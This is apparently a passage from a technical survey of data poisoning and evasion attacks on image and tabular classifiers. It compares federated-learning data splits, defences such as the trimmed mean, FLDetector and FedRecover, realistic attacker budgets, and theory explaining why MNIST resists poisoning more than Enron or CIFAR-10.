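There may not be much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learning method needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence with N training examples can tolerate many more than N/n false ones. If digits take about 60 examples and photographs about 2,500, the limit is around 1,000 false examples for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10, close to the pattern Levine and Feizi found. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence,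 provided each model learns as efficiently as possible. The most promising way to strengthen the guarantee on CIFAR-10 would then be to find models that learn from fewer photographs, rather than better ways of voting.

### RobustBench and evasion attacks on CIFAR-10

For evasion attacks, researchers usually compare models on RobustBench, a public ranking. Carlini and Wagner had shown that defences often look strong only because their inventors tested them with weak attacks. To avoid this, RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no adjustment by hand. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and on which none of the attacks succeeds. *RobustBench* (2020), the project's paper, covers more than 120 models.

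In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. This is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a tenth of the usual limit on MNIST, and people can barely see the difference. A 2019 model used as an example in RobustBench's software instructions has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, which means an attacker could fool it on about four photographs in ten. Madry and colleagues reported 46% for their network in 2017.

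A fixed set of attacks makes scores comparable, but it can't replace adaptive attacks. The ranking also leaves out ordinary models, so readers can't see how much less accurate robust models are on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that the newest robust models come closer to them than early ones did, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100. Researchers disagree about whether this gap is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued from theory that it is, while others have tried to reduce it with better training methods.

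## MNIST and CIFAR-10 divided among simulated federated clients

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are each a single collection of images, so researchers who use them for federated learning have to simulate the clients, usually by dividing the training images among 100 of them. The method of division determines how much the clients' data differ, and attackers are harder to detect when the data differ a lot.

### Four ways to divide the images

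The simplest method is a random split, such as shuffling MNIST's 60,000 training images and giving 600 to each of 100 clients. Every client then has about 60 images of each digit, so the split is i.i.d.

McMahan and colleagues also tested their algorithm on clients with very different data. They sorted the images by digit, divided them into 200 label shards of 300 images and gave each client two shards at random. Each digit fills about 20 shards, so most clients get two digits and about one in ten gets only one. A client that has only 4s and 9s sends updates that push the shared model toward classifying every image as a 4 or a 9.

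The group-bias split of Fang and colleagues has one group of clients per class and lets the researcher adjust how much the clients' data differ. As described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), an image goes to the group for its own class with probability p, and to each other group with probability (1 − p)/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes. Within a group, the images go to clients at random. With MNIST, 100 clients and p = 0.5, a client in the group for 7s gets about 300 sevens and 33 of each other digit. At p = 0.9, it gets about 540 sevens and 7 of each other digit. At p = 0.1, each image is equally likely to go to any group, so the split is i.i.d.

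The Dirichlet split draws the clients' shares of each class from a probability distribution. For the frogs in CIFAR-10, for example, the researcher draws random shares q₁, q₂, …, q_N for the N clients, which add up to 1, and client i gets the fraction q_i of all the frogs. The other classes get new draws. The probability density of a set of shares is proportional to

(q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N)^(α − 1),

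where the researcher chooses α. Suppose there are only two clients. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they share the frogs equally, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 if one of them gets 99%. At α = 2 the exponent is 1, so the lopsided division is about 25 times less likely than the equal one. At α = 0.1 the exponent is −0.9, and the lopsided division is about 18 times more likely.

With 100 clients, the average client gets 500 CIFAR-10 images regardless of α. It lacks about one of the ten classes at α = 0.5 and five or six at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, the clients also differ greatly in size, with roughly one in eight getting more than 1,000 images and a few getting fewer than ten.

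Khan and colleagues compared the two adjustable methods on CIFAR-10. With the group-bias split, all clients had nearly the same number of images, and all had some images from every class except at p = 0.9. Clients in the same group also had nearly the same mix of classes, so the 100 clients were effectively of only ten types. With the Dirichlet split, each client differed from all the others in both number of images and mix of classes, which Khan and colleagues consider closer to real federated data.

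The two scales run in opposite directions, so papers are easy to misread. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) varies its setting from 0.1 to 1, where 0.1 means i.i.d. data. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) uses the same range on MNIST, but there 0.1 is the most uneven setting.

### FEMNIST and its 3,400 writers

FEMNIST is already divided into 3,400 clients, each holding the handwriting of one person. It contains 671,585 greyscale images of digits and uppercase and lowercase letters, in 62 classes. Each client has about 198 images on average, or roughly three per class.

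Real writers differ in how they form digits as well as in how many of each they have. For example, only some put a bar through the 7. None of the four methods above reproduces this, because they all spread each person's digits across many clients. A researcher could also divide MNIST by writer, since Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction identifies who wrote each digit.

A few other datasets also have natural clients. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* uses a collection of human activity data and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, neither of which needed an artificial split. The Stack Overflow dataset, made up of posts from the programming site, has 342,477 users and about 136 million training examples.

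### Why similar clients expose an attacker

Aggregation rules such as the trimmed mean screen for values that stand out. If the honest clients have similar data, they send similar updates, so an attacker has to send a similar update to avoid notice.

In the earlier example of an attack on the trimmed mean, eight honest values ran from −3 to 4, with a mean of 0.5. Two attackers sent −4, just beyond the honest range, and moved the result to −0.5. If the honest clients had more similar data, their values might run only from 0.15 to 0.85, again with a mean of 0.5. The attackers would then each send 0.05. The server again drops the two lowest and two highest values, and the rest have a mean of 0.4. The attack now moves the result by 0.1 instead of 1, and the parameter still moves in the right direction.

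Experiments on MNIST fit this explanation, including those by Fang and colleagues mentioned earlier, although their errors also rose without an attack and their attack on Krum showed no clear trend. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) used the same split and found that every attack it tested did more harm as the clients' data diverged. In *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, uneven data also increased the strongest attack's lead over the others when 20% of clients were malicious.

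By contrast, Fang and colleagues found that longer training on each device weakened their attack, because the clients' models became more accurate and more alike, leaving less room for manipulation. The attack still did substantial damage with ten steps of local training per round.

### A survey of 50 defences

If similar clients make an attacker easy to spot, a defence tested only on similar clients will look better than it is. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on federated defences from leading venues to see how common such tests are.

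| Choice of test | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST | About 30% |
| FEMNIST | 20% |
| i.i.d. data | About 50% |
| FedSGD, a slow training method | About 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% |
| Very many clients, with only a few selected per round | 24% |
| Results for individual clients | 4% |

The 30% figure for MNIST is ambiguous. In the abstract, it is the share of papers that use MNIST alone, but the body of the paper only describes MNIST as the predominant dataset, at 30%. If the abstract is right, about 15 of the 50 defences were not tested on anything harder than digits.

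Khan and colleagues call MNIST "intrinsically robust", meaning it is so simple that an attack may fail on it whether or not the defence works. To test how much this and the other choices matter, they retested three defences, normally with 20% of the clients malicious and the attack that Fang and colleagues designed.

### The trimmed mean on four datasets

Khan and colleagues first tested the trimmed mean with federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues. The attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point according to one passage of the paper, and from 98% to 96% according to another. Accuracy fell more on FEMNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. It fell most on CIFAR-10, by 50 points.

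Models trained on MNIST did much worse with FedSGD, in which each client computes and sends a single gradient per round. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%. Federated averaging had reached 98% in 50 rounds, and Khan and colleagues conclude that fast training protects a model because attackers get fewer chances to interfere. Robustness on MNIST therefore depends on the training method. It also depends on the aggregation rule, since a single Byzantine client can control the plain mean on any dataset.

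Overall accuracy can hide part of the damage. On FEMNIST, the attack lowered it from 82% to 66%, and accuracy was below 66% for most individual writers. In another test, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except one. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% on the full, balanced dataset, so the attack seemed to do less harm. But the one large class had raised the overall figure, and the average of the ten classes' accuracies was only 27%. This problem doesn't show up in the usual versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their classes are all about the same size.

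### FLDetector and FedRecover

FLDetector is designed to find and remove malicious clients. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from recent changes in the shared model. A client gets a high suspicion score if its actual updates are far from the predictions. The server then groups the clients by score and removes the group with the highest scores.

Khan and colleagues made the task slightly harder by adding noise to the images or labels. FLDetector still detected every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest clients, but it detected none of the attackers on FEMNIST. They attribute this to the variation in the writers' data, which spreads out the honest updates and makes a malicious one harder to distinguish. That is plausible, but FEMNIST also has six times as many classes as MNIST and about a third as many images per client. Repeating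 the test with FEMNIST images shuffled randomly among the clients would show how much of the failure is due to differences between writers.

The researchers then designed an adaptive attack. Each attacker calculates the update that the server will predict and adds a deviation about as large as the server's usual prediction error. The table shows the results when 20% of the clients are malicious.

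| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedSGD (%) | Honest clients expelled, FedSGD (%) | Attackers missed, federated averaging (%) | Honest clients expelled, federated averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 45 | 100 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 62 | 100 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33 | 35 | 67 | 17 |
| FEMNIST | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

FLDetector now missed every attacker on MNIST, a worse result than on CIFAR-10. With FedSGD, it also expelled nearly half of the honest clients. Its earlier perfect score on MNIST had depended on an attack that was not designed to evade it, as had the results of some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke.

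The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training. Once the malicious clients are identified, the server retrains the model without them, estimating most of the honest clients' updates from the stored ones so that those clients do less work. The honest clients compute exact updates only at the beginning, at the end and at intervals in between.

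The repair nearly succeeded on MNIST, where accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, one point below its level before the attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy remained 11 and 19 points below that level. The estimates assume that a client's updates change smoothly as the shared model changes, but clients with unusual data drift too far for this assumption to hold. Even the MNIST result is of limited practical use, because the stored updates for one long run took up about 200 gigabytes and, with federated averaging, retraining the honest clients for the same number of exact updates worked just as well. In a harder test, plain retraining reached about 80%, compared with 76% for FedRecover.

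### The same clothes under two splits

In these comparisons, both the images and the clients differ. Khan and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, changing only how the images were split among clients.

| Split | Setting | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-bias | p = 0.1 (i.i.d.) | 89 | 84 |
| Group-bias | p = 0.9 | 84 | 75 |
| Dirichlet | α = 0.5 | 88 | 80 |
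| Dirichlet | α = 0.1 | 86 | 59 |

At the most uneven setting of each split, accuracy under attack was 75% with group bias and 59% with the Dirichlet method. Accuracy without an attack was slightly higher with the Dirichlet split, so the gap wasn't due to its clients being harder to learn from. The attack lowered accuracy by 27 points with the Dirichlet split and 9 with the group-bias split. A newer attack, which searches in every round for the largest change that the aggregation rule will accept, lowered accuracy with the Dirichlet split to 51%.

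The likely reason is that the group-bias split gives each client nine others with almost the same data, so honest updates form tight clusters. Under a Dirichlet split, clients lack such close matches, and their updates are more scattered. A defence that performs well with the group-bias split, even at p = 0.9, may therefore fail when clients' data differ more from one another. However, p = 0.9 and α = 0.1 are not on a common scale, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the type of split and how much from its strength.

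### The cost of controlling a fifth of all phones

The simulations also make attacks unrealistically easy. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the usual experiments with federated learning as companies run it. In the papers they examined, 50 to 100 clients all took part in every round, and the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of them. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients, and the server picks only a small fraction of the phones for each round.

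Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that full control of a phone costs an attacker about $25, so 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could steal passwords instead, and an insider at the app's maker could probably control the server as well. The researchers think an attacker could realistically feed false data to at most 0.1% of the clients, or rewrite the updates of at most 0.01%.

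They tested these limits with the plain mean, using between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated clients. The third dataset, Purchase, consists of shopping histories.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack (%) | False data on 0.1% of clients (%) | False updates from 0.01% of clients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the mean is highly robust in practice. The table supports this for false data, but the conclusion seems too generous for false updates, which lowered accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. Elsewhere, they argue that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a company, since it could benefit a competitor and go unnoticed for a long time. At the price they give, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost only $2.5 million.

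Their case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of clients malicious, at least ten times what they consider realistic, attacks on robust aggregation rules mostly reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Norm bounding, one of the rules that needs the least computation, shrinks any update longer than a set limit. In the earlier example with updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −43, a limit of 2 turns −43 into −2, and the mean becomes 0.25 instead of −10. Without an attack, norm bounding did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Krum reduced it from 86.6% to 46.9% on non-i.i.d. data because it discards every update but one.

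Khan and colleagues found even less harm at large scale. They tested the attack by Fang and colleagues on Stack Overflow, with 50 users selected per round. The attack seriously damaged the plain mean when 20% of the users were malicious, which would be more than 60,000 people's devices. It had no effect when fewer than 2% were malicious.

Much of this argument depends on whether attackers can create fake clients instead of taking over real ones. Fang and colleagues assume that they can, which would make it easy to control 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that companies block fake accounts, and reply that a company that can't should fix that before using federated learning.

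The argument also applies more to phones than to hospitals or banks. In a group of six hospitals, one compromised member is 17% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data had no effect in such small groups, even when the server simply averaged the clients' updates. They dismissed false updates by argument rather than experiment, reasoning that contracts and professional maintenance make them unlikely. A test with 20% malicious clients is therefore reasonable for such groups.

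### Backdoors and random selection

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They point out that many attacks assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, although real servers choose clients at random. If a server selects 10 of 100 clients per round, they calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four among the ten. The exact number is 69 if the server never picks the same client twice in a round. With the usual 20 malicious clients, at least four are selected in only about 11% of rounds.

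Another of their calculations is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but that is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with ten clients only needs the server to pick at least one of them each round. This happens in 67% of rounds, so the chance of it happening five times in a row is about 13%.

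To measure the effect of such assumptions, Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks under two sets of conditions. Every experiment had 100 clients, of which 1 to 10% were malicious. The server selected 10 clients per round and averaged their updates, with no defence. Under ideal conditions, the clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. Under practical conditions, the data followed a Dirichlet split with α = 0.9, and some devices were slow or failed to deliver their updates. The researchers used CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, two text datasets and two tabular datasets, and averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of the training rounds instead of using only the final round.

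Under ideal conditions, several attacks almost always succeeded on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs instead of an artificial trigger still worked consistently, but three others mostly failed. On the shopping data, an attack that divides the trigger among several clients did well at one poisoning rate, but the model's accuracy on normal inputs collapsed at that rate, so an operator would have noticed. Adding malicious clients didn't always make an attack more effective. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 and both text collections.

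Chen and colleagues conclude that ideal conditions exaggerate the danger but that backdoors remain a real threat. Their practical conditions still favor the attacker, since even 1% malicious clients is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for rewritten updates. They also changed the data, devices and connections together, so they did not isolate which of these changes weakened the attacks.

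Uneven data appears to help attackers in Khan and colleagues' tests and to hinder them in Chen and colleagues' tests, but the two results are compatible. Khan and colleagues studied untargeted attacks that have to get past a filter, and scattered honest updates make malicious ones harder to detect. Chen and colleagues' server had no filter, so their attackers did not need to avoid detection. They needed the backdoor to survive the rounds in which the server selected few or none of them, and diverse honest updates may have helped erase it. Random selection also weakens untargeted attacks. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* reports that every attack in its tests became less effective when the server sampled clients at random.

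Companies have adopted few of the proposed defences. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Bulyan. Most rely on federated averaging.

### Use of the two datasets in 2026

Researchers still test new methods mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *FedFG*, Wang, Pan and Yao (2026) present a defence in which the server checks clients' models on synthetic data. They test it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they call standard benchmarks. They use Dirichlet splits with α = 0.5 for all three, and add a more uneven split with α = 0.2 only for MNIST, the easiest of them. Mouri and colleagues test an attack that doesn't require attackers to coordinate. They use the group-bias split on MNIST and vary p from 0.1 to 0.9,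 and the attack kept working at high values of p.

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a September 2026 survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, calls CIFAR-10 and MNIST "foundational" and notes that Fashion-MNIST is becoming more common. It sorts defences into six families and lists the datasets researchers used for each. MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear in all six lists, and FEMNIST in three.

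The survey also reports that the most common non-i.i.d. method gives each client only a few classes, as label shards do, and that the Dirichlet split is also common. Both mainly vary which classes a client has. Few studies also make clients differ greatly in the amount of data or in the images themselves, such as in handwriting, and hardly any let a client's data change over time. Most test only one non-i.i.d. setting, although the same defence can behave very differently under another.

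## Why the same attack damages one dataset and not another

Khan and colleagues call MNIST "intrinsically robust" because attacks on it often fail with or without a good defence. The trimmed mean, for example, lost almost no accuracy there. Suya and colleagues looked for the reason in the simplest setting, linear classifiers with no defence. They ran four of the best known untargeted attacks, let each add 3% false examples, and recorded the one that did the most harm. Three of the four start from a bad model that the attacker wants the victim to end up with, then search for examples that push training toward it. For these, they tried target models with error rates from 5 to 70% and kept the most damaging result.

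The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed more than tenfold between datasets. The table gives the results for support vector machines. Its last two columns contain the ratios that Suya and colleagues use to explain the differences.

| Dataset | Error without attack (%) | Increase under attack (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / constraint size |
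|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains spam and legitimate emails. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. Results for logistic regression were similar, with increases ranging from 1.8 points on the ones and sevens to 33.1 on Enron. Suya and colleagues group Adult with the robust datasets, although its increase of 3.2 points slightly exceeds the poisoning rate and so meets their standard for an effective attack.

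### Separation, spread and constraint size

Only an example's position along one direction, its value of w·x, affects how a linear classifier sorts it. Suya and colleagues train a classifier on the clean data and measure three quantities along its direction:

- Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes: Sep = |mean of w·x in class +1 − mean of w·x in class −1|.
- Spread is the typical distance of examples from their own class average: SD = √(p₊Var₊ + p₋Var₋), where p is each class's share of the data and Var is the variance of w·x within it.
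- Constraint size is the width of the region open to the attacker: Size = max w·x − min w·x, over all points in the constraint set.

Doubling w and b doubles all three quantities without changing any prediction, so the researchers compare ratios. High values of Sep/SD and Sep/Size should indicate a robust dataset.

In the spam filter that counts exclamation marks, legitimate emails had 0, 1 and 2 marks and spam had 7, 8 and 9, so the separation was 7, the spread was 0.82 and Sep/SD was 8.6. When the mail system accepted up to 10 marks, the constraint size was 10, Sep/Size was 0.7, and one false email did no harm. When it accepted up to 25, Sep/Size fell to 0.28 and the same attack let a spam email through.

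Suya and colleagues also worked out the exact best attack for a simplified case with one feature and two equally common classes, whose values follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Training sets only the classifier's threshold and which side of it counts as positive. The best attack puts every false example at one end or the other of the permitted range, with the wrong label. This either shifts the threshold or, if the range is wide enough, reverses which side counts as positive.

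How much a shifted threshold raises the error depends on how far apart the classes are. If the class averages are 6σ apart, a threshold halfway between them misclassifies 0.13% of examples, and moving it by σ raises the error to 1.1%. If they are only 2σ apart, the same move raises the error from 16% to 26%, because many more examples lie near the threshold. Wide separation also makes a swap harder, because the false examples have to outweigh the loss on nearly all the clean data. If a swap did succeed, though, the classifier would get almost everything wrong.

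### The upper bound and its limits

For real datasets with many features, Suya and colleagues could prove only an upper bound. With a poisoning rate ε, the error after the best possible attack is at most

clean loss + ε × ℓ(Size),

where ℓ(Size) is the loss on an example that lies a distance Size on the wrong side of the boundary. The reasoning is the same as for the limit that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated on MNIST, with the clean classifier as the fixed one. If the clean classifier's boundary runs through the permitted region, no false example can be farther than Size on the wrong side of it.

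With the hinge loss, ℓ(Size) is 1 + Size. At a poisoning rate of 3%, a constraint size of 2 adds 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 to the bound. If the clean loss is 0.02, no attack can push the error above 11%. A constraint size of 100 adds 0.03 × 101 = 3.03, which makes the bound useless because the error can't exceed 100%.

The ratios in the table show how useful the bound is on real data. Suppose the average scores of the two classes are 2 apart. On the ones and sevens, a Sep/Size of 0.23 means a constraint size of about 8.7, which adds 0.29 to the bound. On Enron, a ratio of 0.01 means a constraint size of 200, which adds 6.03. Suya and colleagues got lower limits by searching for the classifier that minimizes the bound, as Steinhardt and colleagues had done. Their limits were 20.1% for the ones and sevens and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. These limits also assume that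 training and test errors are about the same. The ones and sevens therefore resist every attack tried so far at this rate, but nobody has proved that an undefended classifier on them is safe.

### Clean error as a poor guide

Poisoning can add more error on a dataset that the classifier initially handles well than on one it handles badly. The classifier gets more than a fifth of Adult wrong before any attack, and poisoning adds little to that error. On Filtered Enron, where it initially gets almost everything right, poisoning adds 33 points.

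Clean error measures how many examples are on the wrong side of the boundary, but not how close the others are to it. If Enron's scores followed bell curves, a Sep/SD of 1.18 would imply a clean error of about 28%, ten times the actual figure. A few emails with extreme scores probably inflate the spread. Most of the other emails would then be on the correct side of the boundary but very close to it compared with how far away an attacker can place false emails.

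Adult fits the explanation less neatly than the table suggests. Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios using only test examples that the clean classifier gets right, because poisoning can't add an error where one already exists. When they used all the test examples, Adult's Sep/SD fell from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. Its Sep/Size was still 0.18, higher than for Dogfish or the fours and nines, so constraint size may explain more of its resistance.

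How vulnerable a dataset appears also depends on whether the increase in error is measured in absolute or relative terms. Attacks multiply the error on the sixes and nines by ten, from 0.3% to 3.0%, but raise the error on Adult by only about 15% in relative terms. An operator who needs errors to be very rare would not consider the sixes and nines robust. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the relative increase may matter more in security applications.

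### How strong the evidence is

A correlation across seven datasets, two of them versions of Enron, can't establish a cause. Suya and colleagues also chose the MNIST digit pairs 4–9 and 6–9 partly because they expected one to be easier to poison than the other. They therefore tried changing one quantity at a time on the 1–7 pair.

In one experiment, false images could have pixel values above 1, which no real image has. Allowing these values doesn't change the clean data, the clean error or Sep/SD.

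| Highest permitted pixel value | Separation / constraint size | Increase under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

This is good evidence that constraint size matters in itself, and it supports the criticism that some early attacks on MNIST looked strong because they used impossible images. The evidence on separation is weaker. The researchers replaced the digits farthest from the boundary with copies of those closest to it, which raised the increase under attack from 2.4 to 8.1 points. But Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.12 along with Sep/SD, so either change could have caused the larger increase.

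Changing the features has a similar effect. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish CIFAR-10's trucks from its ships, using the internal features of various image networks instead of raw pixels. Features from better-trained networks had higher ratios, and classifiers trained on them were harder to poison. The correlation between each ratio and the damage was −0.98. When the networks were trained without images of trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

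The attacks may also be weaker than the best possible ones. The researchers prove that, under the conditions of these tests, the best attack never gets weaker as the poisoning rate rises. Several of the attacks on Enron did less harm at higher rates, so they can't have been optimal.

Dogfish's place in the middle of the table is uncertain for another reason. The attackers could see the test data, and with few images and many features, their false examples exploited the particular photographs in the test set. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the error was 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the training images. Suya and colleagues therefore used both errors to get the 7.9 points. Judged by the test images alone, Dogfish would be nearly as vulnerable as Enron.

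The ratios also depend on the type of model. For small neural networks of similar design, they correctly suggest that CIFAR-10 is more vulnerable than MNIST: earlier attacks added 4.3 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on MNIST. The prediction fails when the networks differ. CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 has higher ratios than MNIST with a small network, which should make it less vulnerable, but a stronger attack added 13.7 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 on MNIST.

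### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* explains vulnerability to targeted poisoning by the number of clean examples, n, needed for a correct prediction. It proposes that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n false examples in a training set of N examples.

The argument for this limit compares two worlds in which the correct label for the target differs. If the worlds produce different data in only 1% of cases, a learner needs on the order of 100 examples before it is likely to see one that distinguishes them. An attacker who alters about 1% of the training data can make the data from one world look exactly like data from the other, and then no defence can determine which label is right. With 50,000 training examples, the attacker needs to alter about 50,000/100 = 500.

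The paper proves this relationship for a few simplified tasks. In one, the learner can already sort examples into k classes and only has to learn each class's name. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning about 1/k of the training data. In another, each class follows a bell curve, and the learner needs more examples as the target gets closer to being equally far from two class centres, so separation matters here too.

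The conjecture applies to each input separately, so a dataset can contain both easy and hard examples. A handwritten 1 is usually easy to learn, while a 6, 8 or 9 takes more examples and should be easier to poison. In the researchers' tests, a defence became stronger when its models could learn from less data. With better data augmentation, each model in Deep Partition Aggregation could learn from about half as many photographs, and the number of false images the vote could tolerate on CIFAR-10 roughly doubled at similar accuracy.

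Suya and colleagues point out that N/n can be too pessimistic for untargeted attacks. An untargeted attacker has to cause errors on many inputs with one set of false examples, and in their tests can only add data. With 250 false images in CIFAR-10, or 0.5%, even the improved vote guarantees none of its predictions. But the best untargeted attack they cite, using 3% poison, lowered an undefended network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. The number n also doesn't depend on the constraint set. Raising the pixel limit on the ones and sevens made the attack up to six times as harmful but left n unchanged, because the clean data stayed the same.

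### Later work on single predictions and large models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested whether easy images are harder to poison. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 data 100 times and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly throughout training. Then they ran Witches' Brew with 1% poison against the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images of each class. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-scoring images and 94% on the low-scoring ones.

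The gap may be partly artificial, because in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, the clean model already predicted that wrong class. Xu and colleagues describe excluding these combinations from a later analysis, but not from this one. The score is also a weak guide to ordinary images. Its correlation with the attack's success on 200 randomly chosen airplanes was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 images each, it didn't predict success consistently. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network had too little data per class to learn the classes well.

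In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how many training labels an attacker must flip to change one prediction. They define this as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every label and also gives the target the attacker's chosen class. They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases, and they instead calculated upper and lower bounds on 15 datasets. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for handwritten 0s and 4s from the UCI archive, to 31% for loan applications. In one case, flipping two labels was enough for a classifier to classify a 0 as a 4.

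A classifier that fits the flipped labels may exist without training finding it. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the altered digits, they got the attacker's answer only 17% of the time. The definition also counts every training example that the classifier would have got wrong anyway, so noisy datasets look harder to attack than they are. The lower bounds averaged less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets, so the true numbers of flips could be much smaller than those reported. The version of Adult in these tests, listed as "Census Income", has 41 features and about 89,000 people, far more than the UCI table has.

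The number of parameters also matters. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proves that a single false example can give an undefended linear or logistic regression any weights the attacker chooses, provided the example's features can take any value. The attacker calculates how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from those weights and adds an example that pulls equally hard the other way. This may require enormous feature values, so limiting them prevents the attack.

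Hoang also shows that two robust methods of combining the examples' gradients fail in models with many parameters. The gradients of honest examples point in nearly random directions and largely cancel out, while those of false examples can all point the same way. With H honest and P false examples, the attacker can choose the weights once the model has at least 169 × H²/P² parameters, or about 1.7 million at a poisoning rate of 1%. The proof assumes honest features with no preferred direction and, in its main version, at least 44 million honest examples. It therefore doesn't cover any of the five small datasets, so tests on them can't confirm or refute it.

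### What the theory suggests about the five datasets

Suya and colleagues tested parts of MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not Iris, Breast Cancer Wisconsin or Spambase, so the claims below about those three are inferences from their theory.

Iris should be very robust when the task is to separate *setosa* from *versicolor*. The two species' petal lengths differ by at least 1.1 cm and together span 4.1 cm, so Sep/Size along petal length is at least 1.1/4.1 = 0.27. This is higher than for any of the MNIST pairs. *Versicolor* and *virginica* overlap and should be easier to poison. An attacker who can insert points with measurements that no real flower could have would have more power over either pair.

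If the researcher limits the Diagnostic measurements, Breast Cancer Wisconsin probably lies between the easy and difficult MNIST pairs, because its classes separate well. The attack by Fang and colleagues seriously damaged the Diagnostic version, but their attackers controlled 20% of the clients and rewrote updates, so the result doesn't contradict this estimate.

Spambase is likely to be the most vulnerable of the three because its features have such wide ranges. Even if every capital letter were in the spam, the average number of capitals per email would differ between the classes by only 718, which is less than 5% of the feature's range. When each feature has its own fixed limits, no direction has a higher Sep/Size than the best single feature. Unless another feature has a much higher ratio, Spambase's Sep/Size is therefore far below MNIST's, though clipping the features would raise it.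 Results on Enron, the most similar dataset that Suya and colleagues tested, support this guess, but Enron's features are different.

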